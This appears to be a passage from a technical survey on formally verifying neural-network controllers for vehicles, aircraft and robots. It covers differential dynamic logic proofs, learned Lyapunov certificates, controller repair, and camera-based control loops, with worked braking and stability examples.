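Such a proof needs a model that combines continuous motion with software decisions. One common model is the hybrid automaton. *Verisig* (Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues, 2018) defines it as having a finite number of modes, each with its own differential equations and a condition that must hold while the system stays in that mode. Guards determine when the system may switch modes, and resets change variables at the switch. For example, a car could have a cruising mode and a braking mode, with a guard that allows the switch to braking once an obstacle is near.

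A hybrid program describes the same kind of behaviour in text. Differential dynamic logic (dL) is a logic for proving statements about hybrid programs. In the table, x′ is the rate of change of x, α and β are programs, and P and Q are conditions.

| Notation | Read aloud |
|---|---|
| x := e | Set x to e |
| x := * | Set x to any value |
| ?Q | Continue only if Q holds |
| x′ = f(x) & Q | Let x change at the rate f(x), for any length of time, while Q holds |
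| α ∪ β | Do α or β |
| α; β | Do α, then β |
| α* | Repeat α any number of times, including zero |
| [α] P | After every possible run of α, P holds |
| ⟨α⟩ P | After at least one possible run of α, P holds |

Most safety claims in dL have the form

init → [(ctrl; plant)*] safe.

This means that if the initial condition holds, then the system is safe after every possible run of the controller followed by the plant, repeated any number of times. The plant's motion may end at any moment, so the claim also covers the time between control decisions.

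The controller in this formula is usually a control envelope, a rule that permits a range of commands in each state, so a single proof covers every controller that follows the rule. KeYmaera X is an interactive theorem prover for dL. The user supplies the invariant and guides the proof, and KeYmaera X checks each step. It can also handle differential equations that have no closed-form solution.

### A braking example

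Suppose a car is at distance d from a stationary obstacle and moving towards it at speed v. Its brakes can decelerate it at up to b. At full braking it travels v²/(2b) before stopping, so it can stop in time if v² ≤ 2bd. At 20 m/s with b = 5 m/s², it needs 40 m.

To see how this condition changes as the car moves, define the margin m = 2bd − v². If the car accelerates at a, then d′ = −v and v′ = a, so

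m′ = −2bv − 2va = −2v(a + b).

At full braking, a = −b and the margin stays constant. Any other permitted acceleration reduces it while the car is moving.

A real controller does not react continuously. If it runs at least once every T seconds, the car may have to keep its current acceleration for that long before it can brake. The margin never rises, so it is enough to check it at the end of the period, when the speed is v + aT and the distance is d − vT − aT²/2. The envelope therefore permits an acceleration a of at least −b if

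(v + aT)² ≤ 2b(d − vT − aT²/2).

If the car would come to rest within the period, the condition is v² ≤ −2ad instead.

Suppose the car is 52 m away and travelling at 20 m/s, and the reaction time T is 0.5 s. Holding that speed for 0.5 s covers 10 m and leaves 42 m. The car needs 40 m to stop, so the envelope permits this. Accelerating at 1 m/s² leaves 41.875 m, but the car then needs 42.025 m to stop, so the envelope forbids it. With a reaction time of 0.1 s, the envelope would permit accelerating at even 5 m/s².

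With E standing for the envelope's condition, and b and T positive, the whole claim is

v ≥ 0 ∧ v² ≤ 2bd → [(a := *; ?E; t := 0; {d′ = −v, v′ = a, t′ = 1 & v ≥ 0 ∧ t ≤ T})*] d ≥ 0.

The initial condition also serves as the loop invariant. It implies d ≥ 0 because v² cannot be negative, and the calculation above shows that one pass through the loop preserves it. A failed test aborts the run, and [α] P covers only runs that finish, so an envelope that forbade every command would count as safe. The envelope used here avoids this problem because it always permits full braking.

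### Putting the network into the automaton

The envelope is a rule, but the car's actual controller is a neural network, so Verisig turns the network into a hybrid automaton as well. For a sigmoid neuron with input z, let g(t) = σ(tz). Then g(0) = 0.5, g(1) = σ(z), and g′ = z·g(1 − g), so solving this differential equation from g(0) over one unit of artificial time gives the neuron's output. Each layer becomes a mode that lasts one unit, and the reset between modes computes the weighted sums for the next layer. The tool Flow* can then analyse the network and plant as a single automaton.

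Ivanov and colleagues tried this on Mountain Car, a standard exercise in which a weak car must back up one hill to gain momentum for another. The network had two hidden layers of 16 neurons. They split the starting range into 13 pieces and verified 12 of them in a total of about three hours. The car reaches its goal within 112 steps, with a reward of at least 90, from any start in those 12 pieces. The remaining piece contained a real failure, with a reward of 88.

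Flow* still follows the loop one step at a time, so these proofs cover a limited number of steps. That is enough for a task with a clear end, such as reaching the top of a hill, but not for a car on a motorway, which must stay safe however long it drives.

### VerSAILLE: proving the envelope once

Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, keep the network out of the plant's proof. Their method, VerSAILLE, has three steps:

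1. Prove a control envelope safe in dL, or take a proved one from the literature.
2. Use ModelPlex, an earlier technique, to turn the envelope into an arithmetic formula that relates the state before a control decision to the state after it. For the braking car, the formula requires that the new acceleration satisfy E and that the controller leave d and v unchanged.
3. Search for a state inside the invariant where the network's command breaks this formula. If there is none, the network inherits the envelope's guarantee for unlimited time.

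The last step is justified by defining a hybrid program that behaves exactly like the network and proving that the envelope permits everything this program does.

The third step checks only an open-loop property, but the dL proof has already shown that any controller obeying this property at every step keeps the system safe. The open-loop properties of ACAS Xu, by contrast, did not make the aircraft safe. If engineers retrain the network, they need to repeat only the third step.

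### Mosaic: conditions that are not linear

The braking condition contains v² and products of variables, and real envelopes combine many such conditions with "and" and "or". Standard network verifiers accept only linear conditions in a fixed format. Mosaic, the second part of Teuber and colleagues' work, handles these nonlinear conditions and their combinations for piecewise linear networks.

Mosaic first adds linear approximations of each polynomial condition. With b = 5 m/s², for example, a distance of 10 m is always enough at speeds up to 10 m/s, and 40 m is enough up to 20 m/s. It then divides the input space into non-overlapping tiles according to which linear conditions hold, and sends one query per tile to an ordinary verifier. This avoids analysing the same inputs repeatedly. For one of the collision avoidance networks, a simple expansion could have produced up to 39 trillion combinations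 of conditions, while Mosaic produced about 19,000 queries.

The approximations can cause false alarms. A car at 15 m/s needs 22.5 m to stop, but at a distance of 30 m it fails the 40 m rule. Around any given input, a ReLU network computes a single linear formula. Mosaic removes the false alarms by substituting this formula for the network, which leaves only a few variables, and checking the original polynomial condition exactly. The method is sound and complete, but its worst-case running time is exponential in the number of neurons.

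### Results on cruise control and VerticalCAS

Teuber and colleagues built a tool called N3V and tested it on a car that follows another car driving at constant speed. Each analysis took 47 to 300 s. A network with four layers of 64 neurons gave unsafe commands on about 3% of its inputs, and some of these led to crashes. After two rounds of retraining that often started from the failures, N3V proved the network safe except at distances below 0.08 and relative speeds between −2 and 0.1, where an emergency brake could take over. The benchmark's cars can brake at 100 units, about ten times gravitational acceleration if the units are metres and seconds, so the result is weak evidence of how real cars would perform.

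They also ran four tools from the 2022 closed-loop competition on 0.009% of the same states. NNV took 711 s to prove safety for 0.1 s, and CORA, JuliaReach and POLAR were inconclusive. N3V's analysis covered all the states and unlimited time, and took 124 s. The comparison is uneven because N3V started from a proved invariant, while the other tools had to analyse the motion themselves.

The VerticalCAS analysis reused an envelope from an earlier dL proof. It covered eight networks, one for each previous advisory except "clear of conflict", against an intruder in level flight.

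| Previous advisory | Verdict | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | Safe | 21 min |
| Do not descend | Safe | 17 min |
| Six advisories to climb or descend at a minimum rate | All unsafe | 3.7 to 5.5 h each |

The longer times are for listing every region of unsafe inputs, which numbered between 5,259 and 49,428 per network. Finding the first region took between 2 and 83 minutes. In one case, the system told the pilot to climb and then to descend strongly, and a near mid-air collision followed six seconds after the reversal. The proof for "do not climb" depended on Mosaic's exact check, because the approximation alone raised false alarms. When the intruder was also climbing or descending, even the two otherwise safe networks had counterexamples.

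Julian and Kochenderfer's guarantee for VerticalCAS can still hold, because their networks had 125 neurons each, compared with 270 in the networks checked with VerSAILLE. VerSAILLE also checks every state in the invariant, including states that the aircraft might never reach if the same networks were in control from the start.

A zeppelin controller flew for 30,000 steps in random wind without crashing, but N3V found potentially unsafe commands in large parts of the controller's input space. Ordinary testing missed the failures because they required sequences of gusts that random wind almost never produces.

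### The highway study

*Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) applies the method to a public challenge in which a controlled car shares a single-lane highway with another car. The other car may choose any acceleration within its limits at any time. The controlled car reacts at least every T seconds, and its brakes may deliver any force between a minimum and a maximum.

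When the controlled car is behind, the invariant compares where the two cars would stop:

xₑ + vₑ²/(2B_min) + L < xₒ + vₒ²/(2B_max).

Here xₑ and vₑ are the controlled car's position and speed, xₒ and vₒ are those of the car in front, and L is a car's length. B_min is the controlled car's weakest guaranteed braking, and B_max is the strongest braking of the car in front. If both cars drive at 30 m/s, with B_min = 5 and B_max = 8 m/s², the gap beyond one car length must exceed about 34 m. The envelope adds an allowance for reaction time. KeYmaera X proved that the cars never collide, whether the controlled car is behind or ahead. Checking each proof took about 15 s.

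The networks did much worse than the envelope. The first network, with two layers of 256 neurons, had no crashes in 1,000 simulations. NCubeV (also called N3V) then found 14,917 regions of unsafe inputs in 3.6 hours, and simulations started from these regions produced 538 crashes. When the car in front braked hard and the controlled car had only its weakest brakes, the controlled car crashed in 99.6% of 1,000 runs. Overriding unsafe commands during the drive with the ModelPlex formula prevented all of these crashes.

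A second network, with two layers of 16 neurons, was trained with frequent emergency braking by other cars. It also had no crashes in 1,000 test runs, but NCubeV again found thousands of failures.

Prebet and colleagues traced many of the problems to differences between the challenge's written specification and its simulator:

| Written specification | Simulator |
|---|---|
| The brake command slows a moving car | The command lowers a target speed, so a car at 10 with a target of 20 speeds up to 15 |
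| The car in front may brake at full force | The car in front follows a model designed for studying congestion, and rarely brakes hard |
| The controlled car's brakes may be weaker than their maximum | The brakes always deliver full force |
| Motion is continuous | Motion advances in Euler steps |

They changed the simulator's settings to fix the first difference and trained new networks. The last network produced crashes that seemed to contradict the proof, since they happened even when the controlled car braked fully. The crashes they examined disappeared when the simulator used smaller time steps. In the braking example, a simulator that holds the speed constant during each 0.1 s step makes the car travel 41 m before it stops, 1 m more than the true distance.

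The proof applies to the written specification, which Prebet and colleagues treated as correct. They acknowledge that in other projects the error could be in the model instead. A proof about the wrong model would not show that the car is safe, but writing the model down at least made these differences visible.

### The Autoware study

Autoware is open-source driving software used in research and on real roads. *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (Ishii, October 2026) studies the component that makes a vehicle follow a planned path. The controller is conventional, not neural, but the study shows what is needed to connect a dL proof to a large existing program.

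Ishii used KeYmaera X to prove two properties of a simplified vehicle model. First, the vehicle stays close to an arc leading to its target point and has a suitable speed whenever it gets there. Second, from any reachable state in which the vehicle is moving towards a target ahead, some permitted sequence of commands brings it to the target. Ishii then recorded Autoware driving in two simulators and checked whether its commands met the model's conditions.

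With tolerances of 0.2 m and 0.8 m/s, the vehicle met all the conditions and reached the target in 84% of the recorded segments in the simpler simulator and 77% in the more detailed one. In these experiments, it reached the target whenever it met the conditions, but the proof does not guarantee this, since it shows only that some permitted commands reach the target. In about a tenth of the segments, the starting state violated the model's assumptions, so the proof did not apply. Neither property covers collisions with other vehicles.

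### What the method costs

The proofs still need expert work. Ishii had to redo earlier proofs of a similar model from scratch because they relied on features that newer versions of KeYmaera X no longer have. Ishii also had to keep trigonometric functions out of the model because they make the proofs difficult. The same proof can apply to many controllers, so the effort is easier to justify for a common task, such as keeping a distance, than for a one-off machine.

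VerSAILLE also leaves a gap between its two proofs. Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, point out that people join the network's proof to the plant's proof on paper. They extended Vehicle, a language for stating what a network must do, so that the same statement goes to a network verifier and to any of four general theorem provers. In one example, a car must stay on the road in a shifting crosswind. The proof requires only that

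|N(x₀, x₁) + 2x₀ − x₁| < 1.25

whenever the current and previous position readings, x₀ and x₁, are between −3.25 and 3.25. They also proved unlimited-time safety for a model of a medical device with a neural controller.

The most serious restriction is probably that the method needs a known envelope. Cars and aircraft have well-understood rules for braking and climbing, but many machines have none, and synthesising envelopes automatically is still a research topic. Network size is another limit. The largest network that Teuber and colleagues had verified in 2024 had 270 neurons.

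A safe network can still fail the check. Suppose a network never drives the braking car above 10 m/s but would give a bad command at 20 m/s. VerSAILLE rejects it because the invariant includes states with a speed of 20 m/s. A smaller invariant that excludes those speeds would solve the problem but would need its own proof. The user can also restrict the range of speeds, but the guarantee then covers only runs that stay within that range.

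## Learning stability certificates and repairing controllers that fail

When engineers don't know a control envelope for a machine, they can try to learn a proof of stability or safety together with the controller. A learner proposes a controller network and a certificate, which is a function whose properties prove stability or safety. A verifier checks those properties over a whole region of states and returns either a proof or a counterexample. The learner trains on the counterexample and tries again. Researchers call this counterexample-guided inductive synthesis. Engineers can also repair a controller that has failed verification by starting the procedure from that controller.

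### What a certificate has to satisfy

The Lyapunov function introduced earlier is one kind of certificate. For the small example from the reachability analysis, with x′ = 1.2x + u and u = −0.8x, the function V = x² meets all the conditions. It is zero at the target x = 0 and positive elsewhere. The next state is 0.4x, so V falls from x² to 0.16x², a drop of 84% at each step.

Actuator limits restrict the starting states from which a controller can succeed. Suppose the command can't exceed 0.8 in either direction. For x above 1, the loop is then x′ = 1.2x − 0.8. A run that starts at 4 stays there, and one that starts above 4 moves away from the target. Below 4, V still falls, but only by 13% at x = 3 and by 1% at x = 3.9. The region of attraction is the set of all starting states from which the system converges to the target. Here it is the interval between −4 and 4. For most systems, a certificate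 covers only part of this region.

Verifiers usually check a box of states, but a decrease in V does not guarantee that the system stays inside the box. For example, if V = x² + 100y², a jump from (0.9, 0.9) to (2, 0.1) reduces V from about 82 to 5 but leaves the box in which both coordinates are between −1 and 1. Earlier methods therefore required V to decrease throughout the box and certified only the largest set of the form V < ρ that fits inside it.

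Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, use a less restrictive condition. It requires that, for every state in the box, either V is at least ρ, or V falls by at least a fixed fraction and the next state is also in the box. The certified region is the part of the box where V < ρ, and it can extend to the sides of the box. In their two-dimensional example, where x′ = 0.9x and V is the sum of squares, the condition certifies the whole square instead of the inscribed circle, an area 27% larger. The verifier also no longer rejects a controller because of states outside the certified region.

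A barrier certificate proves that a system stays in a safe set, without proving that it settles anywhere. It uses a function h that is positive inside the safe set and zero on its edge. According to the tutorial by Li and colleagues, the set is invariant in continuous time if dh/dt ≥ −αh throughout it, for some positive α. The margin m = 2bd − v² from the braking example has this property at full braking, because m then stays constant. For other accelerations a, the condition becomes

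2v(a + b) ≤ αm.

At 52 m from the obstacle and 20 m/s, with b = 5 m/s², the margin is 120. If α is 1 per second, the car must brake at 2 m/s² or harder. If α is 2 per second, it may accelerate at up to 1 m/s². A larger α lets the controller use up the margin faster. These figures assume the controller reacts continuously, whereas the earlier envelope allowed for a reaction time.

### From linear controllers to quadrotors

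Chang, Roohi and Gao (2020), in *Neural Lyapunov Control*, trained a network as the Lyapunov function for continuous-time plants. The training penalty was the average amount by which sampled states violated the Lyapunov conditions. The solver dReal then searched the whole region for further violations. Its numerical tolerance can produce false counterexamples, but these are harmless because they only add a few extra states to the training. If dReal finds no counterexamples, the conditions hold throughout the region.

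The method produced certificates for an inverted pendulum, a vehicle following a path, a ducted fan and a two-link balancing robot. Chang and colleagues report regions of attraction 300% to 600% larger than those of a linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), a standard linear controller. For the fan and the robot, they relaxed the conditions slightly to avoid numerical problems in the solver. Training took about 235 times as long for the robot as for the pendulum. The certificates were true neural networks, but the controllers were almost always linear.

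Dai, Landry and colleagues (2021), in *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control*, also trained neural controllers. They used leaky ReLU networks for the controller, the certificate and the plant. Because these networks are piecewise linear, a mixed-integer program can find the state that most violates the Lyapunov conditions, or prove that no state violates them. They verified the conditions for a pendulum over a full turn and angular speeds of up to 5, and for a planar quadrotor, a drone that moves in a vertical plane, over tilts of up to 90 degrees. Training and verification took up to three hours for the pendulum and a day for the quadrotor. In 10,000 simulations, the neural controller stabilised the quadrotor 9,996 times, while LQR stabilised it 8,078 times.

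These proofs apply to the learned model of the plant. For a quadrotor moving in three dimensions, with 12 state variables, the model was noticeably inaccurate, because a more accurate network would have been too large for the solver. When Dai and colleagues simulated the original equations of motion, V sometimes rose, which violated the certificate's conditions. The drone still always reached its target.

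Yang and colleagues removed two of these restrictions. They used the equations of motion directly and replaced the slow solver used in training with a faster gradient search for counterexamples. They ran the verifier α,β-CROWN only after training. It took 1.1 hours on the planar quadrotor, over almost the same box as in the earlier work.

They also certified controllers that don't observe the full state. A second network, the observer, estimates the state from the measurements, and the certificate must cover its estimation errors too. This turns a pendulum with two state variables into a problem with four. The only measurement was the pendulum's angle, and the motor could produce just a third of the torque needed to hold the pendulum horizontal. Verifying the pendulum took 94 s. They also verified a quadrotor that held its height using six lidar rays, which took 8.9 hours in eight dimensions.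 The observer starts with an uncertain estimate, but the measurements are free of noise. The controllers had only two or three layers of eight neurons.

### Training for the verifier

A controller can have no counterexamples and still be hard to verify if the verifier's bounds are too loose. Shi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, therefore train on the bounds. They divide the box of states into smaller boxes, compute an upper bound on the violation in each, and adjust the networks to reduce those bounds. If a box still fails, they split it in two and continue training. The final verification starts from the resulting boxes.

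This cut the verification time for the planar quadrotor from 1.1 hours to 49 seconds, with a certified region 16 times as large. For the lidar version, the time fell from 8.9 to 0.8 hours and the region became 164 times as large. In their tutorial, Li and colleagues report a smaller, fivefold speed-up for a planar quadrotor.

Training also has to determine how large the region of attraction can be. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) uses a function described by the mathematician Zubov, which is zero at the target and rises to 1 exactly at the edge of the true region of attraction. The first training stage approximates this function with samples from inside and outside the current estimate of the region, and enlarges the training box as simulated runs travel further. The second stage removes counterexamples.

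α,β-CROWN took about 4 s to verify each of six problems with two state variables, while dReal took between 114 s and 11 hours. For a pole balanced on a cart, the certified region had about 330 times the volume of the previous best, which is equivalent to being about 4.3 times as wide in each of its four dimensions.

The planar quadrotor's estimated region was about 150,000 times as large in volume, or seven times as wide in each of six dimensions. But the only evidence for the full region is that a gradient search found no counterexample. For the three-dimensional quadrotor, longer searches still found violations, although more than a million simulated runs all converged.

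| Work | System and number of variables | What the verifier proved | Verification time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Planar quadrotor, 6 | Region of attraction | 1.1 h |
| Shi and colleagues | Planar quadrotor, 6 | Larger region of attraction | 49 s |
| Yang and colleagues | Planar quadrotor with lidar, 8 | Region of attraction | 8.9 h |
| Shi and colleagues | Planar quadrotor with lidar, 8 | Larger region of attraction | 0.8 h |
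| Li and colleagues (2025) | Cart and pole, 4, continuous time | Convergence to a small set around the target | 21 h |
| Li and colleagues (2025) | Planar quadrotor, 6, continuous time | Only that runs stay in a smaller set | 58 h |
| Li and colleagues (2025) | Three-dimensional quadrotor, 12, continuous time | Nothing | – |

Verification is harder in continuous time because the verifier must bound the product of V's gradient and the plant's dynamics, and linear bounds on products are loose.

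*PolarNet* (2026) has the learner propose a certificate network that is flat at only one point. This helps because V's rate of change is zero wherever V is flat, so any flat point other than the target violates the condition. *Neural-NPV Control* (2026) trains controllers and certificates that also take the plant's parameters as inputs, and searches for counterexamples over states and parameters together.

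### The gap around the target

Many of these proofs leave out a small neighbourhood of the target, because V changes very little there. In the small example, V falls by 0.84x², which is less than a millionth at x = 0.001, so a verifier whose bounds are off by a millionth can't confirm the decrease. A neural certificate may also have its minimum slightly away from the target.

A check that leaves out the neighbourhood of the target can miss a real fault. Suppose the controller's output is too high by 0.001, so that x′ = 0.4x + 0.001. V = x² still falls at every state more than 0.01 from the target, so a check that covers only those states would pass. But every run settles at about 0.0017 instead of 0. *Neural Lyapunov Control* had an error of this kind. According to Li and colleagues (2025), its controllers did not necessarily give the command that holds the system at the target, so the convergence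 guarantee was unsound. Dai and colleagues and Yang and colleagues avoid this by subtracting the network's output at the target and adding the correct holding command.

The guarantee from the rest of the proof depends on the shape of the excluded set. If the set is a box, a run may enter it and leave again. Li and colleagues (2025) instead exclude a set of the form V ≤ c₁. They prove that V decreases wherever it lies between c₁ and a larger value c₂, and that no run can leave through the sides of the training box. Every run that starts with V ≤ c₂ therefore enters the smaller set in finite time and stays there, though it may circle the target or settle near it. This is often good enough for a drone that must hover within a few centimetres of a point, provided the set is that small.

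A coding error can make the gap much larger than intended, so its size should also be checked. *Neural Lyapunov Control for Discrete-Time Systems* (2023) included an aircraft with six state variables, each between −1 and 1. The verification was meant to skip only states in which all six variables were within 0.1 of zero, which make up a millionth of the volume. Yang and colleagues found that the code skipped every state in which any one variable was that close to zero, which works out to 47% of the volume. After the developers corrected the code, it could no longer complete training for this aircraft.

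### A certificate for a real balancing robot

Sum-of-squares verification proves that a polynomial is never negative by writing it as a sum of squared polynomials. In the small example, the drop in V is 0.84x², which is already a square. For harder polynomials, a solver looks for such a sum using semidefinite programming, a form of optimisation that takes polynomial time. The method can also handle ReLU neurons, because y = ReLU(z) is equivalent to the polynomial conditions y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and y(y − z) = 0.

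Detailleur, Wahby and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesis and SOS-based Stability Verification of a Neural-Network-Based Controller*, applied this to a 14 cm tall robot that balances on two wheels. They trained a network to imitate model predictive control, which plans ahead by solving an optimisation problem at every step and was too slow for the robot's small computer. They proved that the network stabilises the robot's model near the upright position, and computed part of the region of attraction. No controller could stabilise the robot from every state, because its motors are limited to 2 volts.

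On the real robot, the network balanced and followed commands better than an LQR controller. The test supports the network's practical value, but the certificate is for a simplified model. The model leaves out the play in the gears, for instance, which Detailleur and colleagues say affects control performance.

Sum-of-squares certificates need an independent check because the solvers are sensitive to rounding errors. In their experiments, Chang and colleagues rechecked such certificates with dReal, and only the one for the pendulum passed.

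### Three ways to repair a controller

Suppose a faulty network replaces the controller in the small example and computes u = −0.1 ReLU(x) + 0.8 ReLU(−x). Negative states still shrink to 0.4x, but positive ones grow to 1.1x. Every state between −1 and 1 must shrink by at least 10% per step. The verifier returns the counterexample x = 1, where the next state is 1.1 but should be at most 0.9.

**Retraining on counterexamples** changes the weights until the command at x = 1 is low enough. One way to do this is to lower the network's output by 0.2 everywhere. The system then moves from 1 to 0.9, as required, but every state between −0.4 and 0.1 now breaks the requirement. All runs settle at −1/3, even those starting from positive states, which the original controller kept positive. Retraining then requires more counterexamples, and each new round can introduce further failures.

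**Editing weights under constraints** means searching for the smallest weight change that provably fixes the controller's behavior throughout a region. Within one linear piece of a ReLU network, the output is linear in the last layer's weights, so a linear requirement holds throughout the piece if it holds at the corners. If a is the first neuron's weight, a positive state x moves to (1.2 − a)x. The requirement holds on all of [0, 1] if a is between 0.3 and 2.1, so the smallest edit raises a from 0.1 to 0.3. This neuron is inactive for negative states, so the edit can't affect them. In a larger network, most neurons are active in many regions, so old guarantees are preserved only if they are included in the constraints, and sometimes no edit meets all of them.

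**Reachability-guided repair** computes the closed loop's reachable set over several steps, measures how far it extends beyond the permitted states, and adjusts the weights to reduce the excess. Suppose all runs from [−1, 1] must be within 0.7 of the target after five steps. The faulty controller's set extends to 1.61, and raising a to 0.27 reduces this to about 0.696. This meets the five-step requirement, but the state shrinks by only 7% per step, so the controller still fails the 10% requirement.

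| Repair | From a positive state x | From a negative state x |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.1x | 0.4x |
| Retraining on x = 1 | 1.1x − 0.2 | 0.4x − 0.2 |
| Smallest weight edit | 0.9x | 0.4x |
| Reachability-guided, five steps | 0.93x | 0.4x |

The smallest change can also produce a poor controller. After the weight edit, a positive state takes 22 steps to shrink to a tenth of its size, compared with three steps under the original weight of 0.8.

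### Failures that move elsewhere

Dai and colleagues saw the same problem in larger systems. Their learner overfitted to the counterexamples it had collected, which they think caused large violations in other states. On the planar quadrotor, the training error fluctuated greatly from round to round. They compared retraining on counterexamples with a second method, which reduces the worst violation in the whole region at each step. Retraining was much faster for the pendulum (8 s against 224 s) and about as fast for the planar quadrotor. For the three-dimensional quadrotor, retraining had not finished after five days, while the second method took 66 hours. Dai and colleagues don't regard the comparison as conclusive.

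Shi and colleagues note that further training on bounds can also introduce counterexamples in boxes that had already passed, which they then have to split again.

Retraining works better on a controller that is nearly right. Li and colleagues (2025) tested their two training stages separately and together on the cart and pole. After the first stage alone, all sampled runs converged, but a gradient search found violations every time. The second stage, counterexample training, never produced a verifiable controller on its own. With both stages, all five attempts passed formal verification. The second stage also penalizes changes in V at the target and at the edge of the training box, to keep the repair from changing the certified region too much.

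A repair can also pass verification by weakening the property being verified. Shi and colleagues point out that training can satisfy the Lyapunov condition by making V large almost everywhere, which leaves hardly any states in the region where V must decrease. They therefore add a training term that rewards a large region. An assessment of a repaired controller should compare its certified region and ordinary performance with those of the original.

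Retraining usually changes every weight, so the old proof no longer applies and the verifier has to check the whole claim again. A local edit can avoid some of this work if the proof uses a Lyapunov function V. The condition at each state depends only on the command given there, so if V and the region are unchanged, states where the command provably stays the same need no new check. This doesn't work for proofs that follow the reachable set over time, because a changed command early in the run can take the plant to states that the old analysis never covered, where even the unedited parts of the network may give unsafe commands.

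## Verifying loops that depend on cameras and other learned perception

Most of the proofs so far assume that the controller receives the plant's true state. Many vehicles have to use another neural network to estimate that state from camera images, so a proof for the whole loop must also cover that network's errors.

The standard example is TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system that guides an aircraft along a taxiway. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) describes how it works. A camera photographs the taxiway, and TaxiNet uses the image to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centre line and the angle between its heading and that line. A controller steers according to these estimates, which changes the next image.

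### The missing specification

TaxiNet takes colour images of 360 by 200 pixels, or 216,000 input numbers. Splitting the input range makes many proofs for small controllers succeed where they would otherwise fail, but it is infeasible with this many inputs. Even a grey image of 8 by 16 pixels has 128 inputs, and halving the range of each one gives about 3 × 10³⁸ pieces.

Most combinations of pixel values look like noise, for which there is no correct output. A useful proof would cover only the images that the camera could take from a given state, but no equation describes that set of images. Besides the state, each image depends on the light, the weather, skid marks and where the dashes of the centre line fall.

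Engineers could write down what ACAS Xu should do in a given situation because its inputs are distances, angles and speeds. A pedestrian detector should output "pedestrian" whenever the image contains one, but nobody can write "contains a pedestrian" as a formula over pixels, since that formula would itself be a perfect pedestrian detector. People can label images one at a time, but the resulting test set covers only those images. Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*, call the correctness of perception models "hard if not impossible to specify".

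A common substitute is robustness, which requires the network's output to stay nearly the same when every pixel of a given image changes slightly. This doesn't establish that the original output was right. It also leaves out most changes that occur outdoors, such as shadows, which change some pixels a lot and others not at all. Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025) make a similar objection in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*.

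Hsieh and colleagues suggest specifying the whole system instead. A lane is hard to define by pixel brightness, but "the car stays in its lane" is a simple condition on the car's position. The network may then misread some images, as long as the loop recovers. A search for failures can use individual images, as in Dreossi and colleagues' work on emergency braking. A proof also needs a mathematical link between the true state and the network's estimate, so it must model either the camera or the network's errors.

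### Replacing the camera with a model

Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, trained a network to produce the images. Their aircraft taxies down a runway at 5 m/s in a flight simulator, with a camera on its right wing. A control network estimates the position p in metres and the heading error θ in degrees, and the steering angle in degrees is

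φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ.

The generator has four inputs: p, θ and two numbers that represent everything else that varies, such as the position of the centre-line dashes. Katz, Corso and colleagues trained it on 10,000 simulated images, reduced to 8 by 16 grey pixels, and connected its output to the control network's input. The combined network has four inputs instead of the control network's 128, and ordinary verifiers can handle it.

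They then applied Julian and Kochenderfer's cell-by-cell method from the collision avoidance work, dividing the positions and headings into 16,384 cells. For aircraft starting anywhere on the runway, up to 10 m either side of the centre line, with a heading error of up to 10 degrees, the reachable set shrank to a small region near the centre within 16 s and stayed there. The analysis was inconclusive for aircraft near the edge and pointing away from the centre. These aircraft probably have too little room to turn back.

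The guarantee covers only images that the generator can produce. To check how well these match the training images, the team computed the closest image the generator could produce to each training image. This revealed a serious fault in an alternative generator, which seemed to produce only views from between the dashes, so a proof using it would not have covered most of the camera's views. But all the training images came from the same 200 m of runway, so a good match does not show that the generator covers other runways or weather. The team also narrowed the range of the two extra inputs from ±1 to ±0.8 after finding unrealistic images near the limits, so the proof covers a smaller set of images.

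A geometric camera model does not need to be learned. *NNLander-VeriF* (Santa Cruz and Shoukry, 2022) applies one to an aircraft landing on a runway. In an ideal pinhole camera, a point X metres to the side and Z metres ahead appears at a distance fX/Z from the centre of the image, where f is the focal length. A runway edge 20 m to the side therefore appears twice as far from the centre at 400 m as at 800 m.

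A ReLU network can't compute this division exactly. Santa Cruz and Shoukry therefore describe the aircraft's state by where the ends of the runway's edge lines appear in the image. In these coordinates, a few sign tests determine whether a line crosses a given pixel, and ReLU neurons can carry them out. They represent the camera as a network with hand-set weights and 68 neurons per pixel for each line, or about 17,400 per line for a 16-by-16 black-and-white image. They connect this network to a controller with two layers of 128 neurons.

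Santa Cruz and Shoukry report that the controller is safe in a modest sense: the aircraft avoids one unsafe region for 20 steps of 0.1 s. To show this, the verifier had to check 4,096 regions of states at an average of 76 s each, which would take about 3.6 days one after another. However, they show times for only 100 random regions and the first 500.

The proof assumes a perfect camera that sees two clean lines on an empty background, so haze, a worn edge line or sensor noise would invalidate it. The generative model includes some of this variation because it learned from images, but it is hard to tell which real images it leaves out. The geometric model's omissions are obvious, and they include almost everything a real camera would see.

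Estornell and colleagues try to reduce this gap by adding uncertainty to a geometric model. Their mapping from states to images includes geometric disturbances, and a verifier can bound it. Tools for state-based controllers can then over-approximate the reachable set, and the method is sound for the disturbances in the model. They demonstrated it on benchmark control tasks.

### When the controller runs faster

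The taxiing proof assumes one steering command per second. A real controller would run faster, which usually improves control but makes the proof harder, as with CartPole. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak, 2024) repeated the analysis at several frequencies, with the same generator and number of cells.

| Control frequency | Cells verified as safe |
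|---|---|
| 1 Hz | 90% |
| 2 Hz | 89% |
| 10 Hz | 76% |
| 100 Hz | 0% |
| Continuous | 84% |

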